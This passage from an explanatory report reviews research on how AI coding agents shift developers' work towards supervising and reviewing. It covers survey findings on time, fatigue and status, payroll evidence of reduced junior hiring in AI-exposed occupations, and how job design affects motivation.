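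The study also predates agents, and Xu and colleagues knew only which developers worked in a language Copilot supported, not which ones used it. Still, the results suggest that Copilot put more pressure on experienced developers. The least active contributors produced more, submitted changes needed 2.4% more revision, and core developers spread their reviewing over about 5% more projects. Agents can produce far more code than autocomplete did, so that pressure could now be greater.

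More recent records point to a bottleneck after coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, which means almost twice as many commits per project as before. Some of these commits may be smaller, but MIT Sloan reports that the researchers attribute the smaller increase in projects to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching apps.

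Developers are also passing some of the reviewing to agents. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, reports on a later study by Sarkar and Cursor of developers at 500 companies. Between July 2025 and March 2026, messages asking for help with code review rose by 51%, architecture by 52% and documentation by 62%. Cursor concludes that the developer's job is shifting to managing the agent's output. But messages of all kinds rose by 44% per user, so the shift was modest. If the category figures are also per user, code review's share of all messages grew by only about a twentieth, for example from 10% to 10.5%. The counts also don't show whether developers relied on the agent's review or went on to read the code themselves.

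## What surveys and interviews report about time, satisfaction and status

Usage records can show that someone interrupted an agent, but not whether that person was tired, bored or proud of the result, so researchers have to ask. Most of the people they have asked are software developers. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers the same questions twice. They received 158 eligible responses in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times.

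### Where engineers think their time goes

Vella and Blincoe asked engineers whether they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when using an AI assistant. By the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code, and 2% said they spent more. The table gives average scores for 88 people who took part in both rounds, where 1 means much less time, 3 about the same and 5 much more.

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
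|---|---|---|
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring (restructuring existing code) | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |

Participants did not spend more time on design, which counts against the hope that AI frees engineers to think about it. Some said they now did more "higher-level thinking", but they mostly described directing the assistant and judging its suggestions.

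None of the six changes is statistically significant by itself. Vella and Blincoe also averaged the first three tasks as creation and the last three as verification. The gap between the two averages grew from 0.26 to 0.53, which is significant. A change in the gap is easier to detect than a change in any single task because the gap combines small movements in opposite directions. It also cancels out a person's tendency to answer "less" to everything.

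The shift is modest, however. The verification average in the second round was 2.92, just under "about the same", so these engineers thought AI had cut the time they spent creating code but had not much changed the time they spent checking it. Only 20% of them moved towards both less creation and more verification between the rounds.

### Work that the usual categories miss

Suppose an engineer without AI spends ten hours a week writing code and five reviewing it. With AI, the writing takes six hours and the reviewing still takes five. The engineer would answer "less" for writing and "about the same" for reviewing. The other four hours could be a real saving, or they could have gone into work the survey doesn't list.

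Vella and Blincoe think some of the time goes into supervisory engineering work, which means directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Directing includes giving the AI context and trying again when the result isn't what the engineer wanted, and correcting includes fitting the output into the existing code.

An engineer building the invoice button with an assistant might spend 15 minutes explaining how the company stores its invoices. This happens after the design is settled and before there is any code to review or test, so it doesn't count as design, review or testing. The engineer judges the assistant's suggested query while still writing the function, so the judging may feel like part of the writing. Earlier studies described extra reviewing, which roughly covers evaluating and correcting the assistant's work but not directing it.

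The evidence for this category comes mainly from written answers. Vella, a practising engineer, coded them alone and discussed them with Blincoe. They did not ask how many hours went into each activity, so they identified a kind of work but did not measure how much of it there is. They propose the category for further research.

The answers also predate the wide use of agents. The most common tools in both rounds were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, so most of these engineers were probably reviewing code suggestions and chatbot answers. Directing may well take up more of the job now that developers write plans for agents to carry out.

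### The productivity-experience paradox

In both rounds, 84% of the engineers said AI had made them more productive. Vella and Blincoe also asked about three aspects of developer experience: feedback loops (how quickly and effectively people get feedback and act on it), cognitive load (mental effort) and flow (concentrating without interruption). A score of 3 means AI makes no difference and a higher score means it helps, so a high score for cognitive load means less mental effort.

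| Effect of AI on | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loops | 3.73 | 3.95 |
| Cognitive load | 3.74 | 3.60 |
| Flow | 3.54 | 3.36 |

Vella and Blincoe call the combination of steady productivity and worsening experience the "productivity-experience paradox". One participant wrote that AI "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process". Prompting the AI, waiting for it and judging its output could interrupt concentration even when the code arrives sooner.

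But "worsening" here means that the benefit shrank. Scores for flow and cognitive load stayed above 3, so people on average still thought AI helped with both. Neither decline is statistically significant, whereas the improvement in feedback loops is. The strongest sign of trouble is that the share of people who rated at least one of the three aspects as worse with AI rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to 25. Most of the 25 complained about flow.

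Changes in experience did not track changes in productivity, but this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because 77% of participants gave the same productivity rating both times. The real decline could be larger than the measured one, because the sample included no one who had given up on AI, and disillusioned users may have skipped the second round.

### How Anthropic's staff divided their work

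*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, and others only a light check. Either way, many seem to have worked more like cyborgs than like supervisors in a hierarchy.

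The surveyed staff mostly kept strategic thinking and design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. They handed over work that was dull, easy to check or low-stakes. On average, they said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One person did not bother using Claude for jobs of under ten minutes. Several called the boundary between kept and delegated work a "moving target". The company's records support them, since design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of its staff's Claude Code use in the six months before the survey.

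Some staff feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and said only someone with experience would recognise the flaw. Some people did tasks without Claude to stay in practice. Another person said their skills were certainly fading, but that they no longer needed them and could get them back. These are people's own impressions, since Anthropic did not test anyone's skills. The survey was also not anonymous, so staff may have hesitated to criticise their employer's product.

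The 0% to 20% figure is probably out of date. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems, and one engineer had written no code for five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). A person may still have to plan and check a change that Claude wrote entirely, so staff could not necessarily fully delegate 80% of their work. Anthropic has polled its staff since, including 130 people on Slack, but METR lists those polls as measures of productivity, so they are unlikely to show whether the worries about skill have grown.

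### Feeling faster and producing more value

People are the best judges of their own boredom or strain, but they can misjudge their speed. In METR's 2025 trial, participants felt faster with AI while working more slowly. Estimates of speed can mislead even when people correctly report how long each task took, because AI changes which tasks they choose to do.

METR tried to separate speed from value in its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But when METR asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

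Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on experiments that would have taken 40 hours without AI, and 10 hours on data dashboards that would have taken 80. All of this would take 120 hours by hand, so the researcher seems to work three times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth only as much as 20 hours of unaided work on experiments, the week's output is worth 60 hours of that work, or 1.5 times what the researcher would have produced in 40 hours without AI. Anthropic's staff estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including some dashboards of this kind.

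Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may also over-represent enthusiasts.

### The effort of supervising

More recent surveys include people who supervise agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these users, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of the sample gave both answers. The demands respondents reported most often were understanding and reviewing code they had not written, keeping track of changes across files,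 sessions or agents, and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete.

People who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with work. They were also somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand. Half the respondents said they sometimes did this because rewriting the code would take too long. Wu and colleagues cannot say which comes first. Tired people may approve code more carelessly, but approving code they don't understand may also make the next round of supervision harder.

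People who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about an agent's actions, such as running commands or reading sensitive files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, because familiar actions carry little risk. But a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code, so reviewing the code later would not reveal it.

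In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) studied 1,488 workers at large US companies, in software and other fields. They use "AI brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using AI too much or monitoring it constantly. About 14% of AI users said they had experienced it, and those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that high levels of AI oversight were associated with 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. ITPro reports that the share affected was 18% in software development, 26% in marketing and about 9% among managers and leaders.

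People with management titles may oversee few agents themselves, so the low figure for managers doesn't show that managing agents is restful. The study also doesn't establish that oversight causes the fatigue. Julie Bedard told Axios that the problem appeared among people seen as high performers, who may already have had the most demanding jobs. Company incentives could add to the strain. According to the article by Bedard and colleagues, quoted in beSpacific (2026), Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers, which rewards them for producing more code than they may be able to check.

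### The tasks developers refuse to give up

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work. Three language models sorted the written answers into five levels of autonomy, and two researchers checked a sample. At the lowest level AI has no role, and at the second it only makes suggestions. At the third it produces work that a person must approve. At the fourth it goes ahead unless someone stops it, and at the fifth it acts with little or no human involvement.

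About three-quarters of the answers were at the third level or below. The typical developer would let AI produce work for approval in programming, testing and running systems, but wanted only suggestions in design, planning, communication and mentoring. Some developers refused any AI involvement in mentoring, one because "relationships are important".

Developers were less willing to let AI make decisions in tasks they enjoyed and identified with, but the effect was small. If a typical developer had a 30% chance of letting AI decide, one who identified with the task one standard deviation more would have about a 25% chance. When a task was mentally demanding, developers were more willing to let AI decide. Developers who felt more responsible for a result were less willing to let AI produce it at all, even if they had to approve it first.

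That last finding is a problem for anyone who relies on human judgement as a safeguard, because demanding tasks may be the ones that need it most. It only partly matches the answers from Anthropic's staff, who kept difficult design problems and gave easy ones to AI. However, Choudhuri and colleagues asked what people would accept, while Anthropic's staff described what they did.

Other differences between developers mattered more than any of these factors. The type of task, developers' feelings about it and their measured traits together explained about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy they accepted. Adding other differences between developers raised that to 49%. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in how much autonomy developers said they gave their agents, with differences between developers explaining about 28% of the variation and differences between activities about 2%.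 A company that leaves these choices to its staff may therefore get very different levels of oversight for the same kind of work.

### Promotion or loss of craft

Some developers describe supervising agents as a move into management. Anthropic staff spoke of being a "manager of AI agents", and one expected to be responsible for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Others felt a loss, including one who had programmed for 25 years and said feeling competent at it was a core part of their professional satisfaction. A different developer had expected to be scared or bored, but instead found that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code".

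How people feel about supervising agents may depend on whether they valued the process of making software or the finished product. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, about a quarter of respondents had mixed feelings, agreeing both that agents made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. The new role is managerial mainly in its tasks, since directing ten agents does not by itself bring a manager's pay or authority over other people.

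In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) describe the developer as both a learner and a teacher. In August 2026, they asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they could not do before. In 45% of the answers, developers described doing familiar work faster, and in 37% they described work that had been out of reach, such as a back-end developer building web pages. Only 12% of the answers described new kinds of work, such as directing agents, setting standards for the agents' output or building tools for them.

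Developers learn when they take the time to understand a solution slightly beyond their ability, and teach when they use a test, specification or instruction file to describe good work. In the invoice example, a developer might learn from an agent how to build the button, then teach the agent that customers may see only their own invoices. The agent could apply that rule to later features, and the developer could work on harder problems.

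Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers who stop learning can become "hollow orchestrators", who keep their role but can no longer follow the work they approve. They expect such people to lose both their judgement and the meaning they found in the job. The survey gives little direct support for this, partly because the question was about what people had gained, though one participant worried about missing more errors as their own knowledge went stale. Otherwise, they rely on research elsewhere, including a year-long study of clinicians who used AI to plan treatments. In that study, early gains in efficiency hid a gradual decline in the clinicians' judgement.

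Teaching an agent could also affect the status of experienced developers. They are valuable partly because they know things nobody has written down, so an employer may need them less once they put that knowledge into instruction files. Choudhuri and colleagues reply that writing it down can sharpen the developer's own judgement and help colleagues learn, but they acknowledge that ownership of these records is unsettled. They ask whether developers should be able to take them to a new job, as professors take their course materials.

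Research on professional identity is at an early stage. *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) is a plan for a study comparing how developers and testers see themselves and adapt to AI. The comparison could be useful because checking other people's code was already the testers' job. If testers mind the change less, that would suggest that developers miss writing code more than they dislike checking it.

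### How colleagues judge AI-assisted work

Developers who use AI heavily can lose some of their colleagues' trust. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants said of reviewing code by someone who relied on AI, "I trust them much less to know what exactly their code is doing". Another would not stake their reputation on an AI's answer without confirming it elsewhere. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 7% of respondents reviewed proposed changes with a lot of AI-generated code in roughly the same way as other changes, and 57% paid more attention to whether such changes were unnecessarily large or complex.

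This extra scrutiny may be prejudice, but it may also be justified, since 65% of the same respondents had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing reviewers identical code and telling only some of them that AI wrote it. Vella and Blincoe suggest that teams make AI use visible so that they can adjust their reviews. But if colleagues think less of people who disclose AI use, some will have a reason not to.

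Avoiding AI can be uncomfortable too. Wu and colleagues found that people who struggled to supervise agents while doing other work were more likely to say that others' productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working. One respondent thought AI was adding more work than it removed, but felt "very pressured to use it".

Senior developers may also lose their informal standing as the people others go to for help. One Anthropic employee sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but accepted that they got better answers and learned faster. But about half of those interviewed said collaboration in their team had not changed. Mentoring was among the tasks that Microsoft's developers least wanted to hand to AI, but senior developers can't protect it by refusing to delegate it, because juniors decide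 whom to ask.

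## What employment data show about junior jobs and management layers

Junior developers can learn from senior colleagues only if a company hires them. Several of the economic models predicted that firms using AI would want fewer beginners and more knowledgeable staff, and some predicted fewer layers of management. Researchers can test part of these predictions with payroll and hiring records, which include people's ages, occupations and pay, but not whether they spend the day directing agents.

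### A 19% gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They ranked occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could take over.

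The 19% figure compares employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs with employment of young workers in other jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 at the end in the exposed jobs and 110 in the rest, and 89 is 19% below 110. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment in this age group fell by only about 2%, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

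Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%, and the ratio of 22- to 25-year-olds to 35- to 49-year-olds fell by roughly 19%. Several models predicted this kind of shift towards experience. But the shift doesn't show that the experienced workers have become supervisors, because a company that stopped hiring juniors and had its senior staff write all the code by hand would produce the same numbers.

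The timing also suggests that delegation to agents is not the main cause. By the same measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, when agents could handle only much shorter tasks and many people were still using chatbots and autocomplete.

The pattern extends beyond software, since it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. In its overview of the evidence, SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, highlights two AI-exposed occupations, one of which is customer service. In both, employment fell among younger workers but stayed fairly stable or kept growing among older workers.

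How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where they mostly use it as an aid. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing off tasks. Greater use as an aid went with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. This pattern resembles Xu and colleagues' prediction that firms will want more knowledgeable workers when AI does the work, but not when it only helps.

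### Fewer hires, not more departures

The gap in young workers' employment between highly exposed and less exposed occupations comes from reduced hiring rather than more departures. In the ADP records, the rate at which people left their jobs has fallen since 2022, and for young workers it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds the same pattern in government records. Employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of industries, counted state by state, fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

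Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger studied seniority within firms that adopt AI and found that fewer people entered junior roles, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Studying adopters is more direct than ranking occupations because it uses some information about what each firm did. But firms choose whether to adopt. A firm short of money may buy AI tools and freeze hiring in the same month. Another may stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI next year, which would make non-adopters look more like adopters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention one partial exception to the hiring pattern, a study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

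In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, found that hiring and departures both fell. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures for people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts:

| Change from November 2022 to March 2026 | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| New permanent hires | −28% | −7.5% |
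| Permanent contracts ending | −23% | −6% |

The fall in hiring in the most exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. But when fewer people leave, a firm has fewer jobs to fill. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees, and 30 leave and 30 join each year. If departures fall by 23% and hiring falls by 28%, about 23 people leave and 22 join, so the firm loses only one or two young employees a year. This may help explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

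Slower turnover is still bad for people seeking a first job because, unlike current employees, they depend on vacancies. It also makes cause and effect harder to separate, since people may be staying in their jobs because other firms have stopped hiring, and firms may be hiring less because fewer people are leaving.

Other studies also link AI exposure to weaker hiring. The Bank of Canada attributes most of the increase in unemployment risk for highly exposed workers since 2019 to greater difficulty finding jobs. These workers continued to leave or lose jobs at about the same rate as less exposed workers. According to ProMarket, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues found little evidence that AI had reduced total employment but found slower hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where young women are concentrated.

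### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Firms could have had reasons other than AI to hire fewer young people in exposed jobs. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made expansion more expensive, and some firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Suppose a company normally employs 100 juniors, had 120 in November 2022 and then went back to 100. Its junior headcount would have fallen 17% since ChatGPT's release even if nobody there had ever used AI.

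Iscenko and Curto Millet, in a critique published by the US think tank EIG (2026), accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but reject the idea that the Stanford figures are an early effect of AI. Part of their evidence, as in several other studies, is that more and less exposed occupations began to differ before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find earlier differences, particularly during the pandemic. They reply that by November 2022 exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others. The later fall therefore took them below that level, which a simple correction of over-hiring would not explain.

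In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) propose working from home as another explanation. Using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, they argue that it is too early to blame AI because the jobs most exposed to it are often ones people can do from home. Remote work could plausibly make firms less willing to hire beginners, who are harder to train at a distance.

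Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds after allowing for each factor. It uses two groups of firms, which differ in how far back their records go.

| Factor allowed for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
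|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Allowing for interest rates and remote work makes little difference to the gap, while allowing for education removes half or more of it. Jobs exposed to AI tend to employ graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 could look like an effect of AI. Alternatively, if AI is good at exactly the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The researchers found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which gives some support to this second explanation.

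With all three factors included, the estimated difference for firms with records since 2018 has a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +3 points, so the true difference could be as large as the original one or zero. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations, since the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked and is concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI. But no one yet has a reliable estimate of how much of the 19% is due to AI.

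The Census Bureau describes the fall in hiring as immediate, yet few firms can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months of its release. Some may have hired less in anticipation, but another change at about the same time could also explain an immediate fall.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Canadian researchers have been more sceptical about AI's role. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports the main finding of a November 2026 Statistics Canada study. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. That is a good reason not to blame AI for the whole decline, but it is more important to know how much further hiring fell in exposed jobs. The French researchers found a large gap even though hiring also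 fell in the least exposed jobs.

The answer also depends on which jobs count as exposed. The main US ranking estimates which tasks a language model could do. The French researchers also had a language model rate tasks, but considered the expertise, physical presence and human contact each required. Their most exposed occupations include translators, journalists and word-processing operators. The Census Bureau's paper uses exposure by industry and state, so a receptionist at a software firm may count as exposed.

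An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), also classifies jobs by whether AI is likely to complement them. It found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whatever a job's exposure and complementarity. Accounting for complementarity could change how a fall in hiring of young lawyers is counted, for example. A ranking based only on text-heavy tasks might put lawyers among the most exposed workers, so the fall would count as a possible effect of AI. If AI is classed as complementary to legal work, lawyers might be in the comparison group instead, which would shrink the gap between the two groups.

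The 19% is best read as a figure for the firms studied, not for the US as a whole. ADP's firms are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the US study, reports that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, with the difference concentrated in education, health care and public administration. The researchers also warn that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation.

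### Deciding, executing and delivering

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, argue that better AI will not cause mass layoffs. They compare software work to a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it as a finished product. AI compresses the middle layer, but they think better models alone will not automate the other two. They expect most other professions to be even better protected, because software has few regulatory barriers and has adopted AI unusually fast.

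Some companies that linked layoffs to AI also had financial reasons to cut jobs. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder said AI had made "smaller and flatter teams" possible. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap's chief executive also cited AI when the company laid off about 1,000 people, after an activist investor had demanded cost cuts. In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble.

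Companies attribute layoffs to AI much less often in legal filings than in press releases. In March 2025, New York State added a checkbox about AI to the notices that companies must file before large layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may be more cautious in a legal form than in a press release, so the filings could understate AI's role as much as the press releases overstate it.

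However, layoff notices don't include juniors whom companies never hired. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI affects employment through slower hiring, because firms that fire people lose the unwritten knowledge they need to use AI well. In another survey they cite, 21% of more than 1,000 executives had made large headcount cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they had put in place. If executives also freeze hiring in anticipation, juniors may lose opportunities before AI can do the work.

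The sandwich model helps explain why juniors would be affected first. Suppose a senior developer spends 30% of the time deciding, 40% executing and 30% delivering, while a junior spends 10%, 80% and 10%. If AI cuts execution time by 90%, the senior's existing work takes 64% as long as before and the junior's takes 28%. To keep everyone busy, the firm would need about 56% more work of the same kind for its seniors and more than three times as much as before for its juniors. It could also have juniors do more deciding and delivering, but they would need to learn how.

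The data on young workers fit this account fairly well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which can be learned from textbooks and written procedures. It grew faster among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about layoffs and the total demand for engineers, but people looking for a first job may still struggle to find one. They accept that individual careers could be difficult even if overall demand stays healthy.

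Their claim that the outer layers will resist automation is harder to test. Employment data up to mid-2026 can show that companies still wanted experienced people, but not whether they will keep wanting them as agents make more of the decisions. Claude already made about 30% of the planning decisions in the coding sessions Anthropic studied.

### Flatter firms and supervisors without titles

Research on firms' hierarchies gives some support to the prediction of fewer management layers. Farach cites a 2025 study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 US public firms, which found that firms reduced management layers after adopting AI. A study by Babina and others also found that firms investing in AI became flatter, with a smaller share of mid-level and senior employees.

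That second finding seems to contradict the payroll data, in which young workers fared worse, but both could be true. "Investing in AI" can mean buying forecasting software as well as chatbots or agents, and these technologies may replace different workers. Seniority also differs from age. A 45-year-old developer with no staff may be junior in a company's ranks but counts as an experienced worker in the payroll study.

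Firms may also become flatter for reasons unrelated to AI. When Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts in May 2026, press reports described them as an AI restructuring. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Intuit's chief executive denied this and said the company was cutting "coordination-heavy roles" and surplus management layers. A firm trying to save money might remove managers and adopt AI in the same year without one causing the other.

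Even if AI does cause the change, these studies concern managers of people, and someone who directs agents may have no human subordinates or managerial title. Suppose a company with 60 developers, six team leads and two directors turns the team leads back into developers, and each of the 66 developers now runs four agents. The company does far more supervision than before, because its developers supervise 264 agents. But its personnel records show only one fewer management layer, six fewer managers and 66 developers, so a study that counts layers or occupations would miss the added supervision.

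Researchers could measure this change by linking personnel records to records of agent use, which would show who starts agents, how many each person runs and who approves the agents' work. They could then check whether people who run many agents get promoted or companies treat supervising agents as an ordinary part of a developer's job.

### Pay and job advertisements

If supervising agents made experienced people much more valuable, their pay should eventually rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted the number of people they employed rather than base pay. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income, so the higher pay that some models predict for the most knowledgeable people might not appear in these figures. Average junior pay could also hold steady if firms now hire only the strongest applicants, even though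 each applicant would be offered less than before.

The available counts of job postings that mention AI are too broad to show whether employers want people who can direct agents. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the share of Canadian postings that mention AI nearly doubled in 2025, to 6%. But a posting can mention AI because the company sells it, because employees use a chatbot, or because the job involves running several agents.

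In Ontario, the share of job postings that mention AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes the rise to a provincial rule that requires employers with at least 25 employees to disclose whether they use AI to recruit or screen candidates. A posting for a warehouse job can therefore mention AI even if the person hired will never use it. It would be more useful to count postings that list specific duties, such as writing specifications for agents or reviewing their code, and to separate junior from senior jobs. Those counts would still need to be compared with actual hires, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less intent on filling.

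## How organisations and professions have redesigned technical jobs

Two developers with the same title, pay and number of agents can have very different jobs because their companies divide up the work differently. One may see a feature through from a customer's request to its release, while the other spends the day approving or rejecting changes made by colleagues' agents.

### The job characteristics model

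In the 1970s, the organisational researchers Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham proposed that five features of a job affect how motivating it is. Skill variety is the range of abilities the job uses. Task identity is how much of a whole, recognisable piece of work a person completes, and task significance is how much that work matters to other people. Autonomy is the freedom to decide how and when to do the work. Feedback is how clearly people can tell from the work itself how well they are doing.

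In this model, the first three features make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results, and feedback lets them know what the results are. Hackman and Oldham combined ratings from 1 to 7 into a single score:

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance)/3 × autonomy × feedback

The table gives invented ratings for three jobs at the company with the invoice service.

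| | Writes code by hand | Reviews a queue of agents' changes | Owns features that agents build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Task identity | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Task significance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Feedback | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Motivating potential | 150 | 13 | 142 |

A developer who works through a queue sees fragments of many features, can't alter their design, and hears about a change again only if it breaks. A developer who owns features talks to customers, writes the specification, directs the agents, checks the result, and finds out whether anyone uses it. The feature owner gets slightly less feedback than a developer who codes by hand, who can see within seconds whether a new line works.

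Later research found that adding the five ratings predicts job satisfaction about as well as multiplying them. The totals here would be 26, 14 and 27, so the choice of formula changes the order of the first and third jobs, but the queue comes last either way. The model also covers motivation but not accuracy. A developer may enjoy owning features and still run more agents than one person can check.

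### Ownership and approval in software teams

Giving one developer a whole feature raises task identity, but a developer who approves a change based on their own specification will tend to miss whatever the specification left out, such as the payment reminders in the deletion example. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in May 2025, it did not let the developer who requested a change also approve it. A second person may notice the omission, but has to spend part of the day on the least motivating of the three jobs. Developers who own features could take turns at that job, so that nobody does it full time.

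Teams can also shorten the review queue by automating some of the checks. Two practitioners interviewed by Stolze and Strässle had set up their build, the automatic process that turns code into a working program, to fail whenever a change broke one of the team's rules. Teams added checks for duplicated code, misuse of outside components and departures from the intended design. Another interviewee kept the rules strict because enforcing them automatically "costs me nothing". Such checks spare reviewers some of the dullest work and give quick feedback to whoever is directing the agent.

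Such practices were not yet standard in late 2025. Stolze and Strässle surveyed 50 computer science alumni and found that 13 used instruction files for agents and six followed a set sequence from requirements to design to tasks. Almost half wanted help with standards for reviewing AI-generated code. The survey did not measure whether any practice reduced errors, and its respondents were mostly senior people from one institution's network. Stolze and Strässle also cite an experiment with 151 professional developers that found no significant difference in how easily other developers could build on code written with AI and code written without it. Extra controls may therefore be more useful on some projects than on others.

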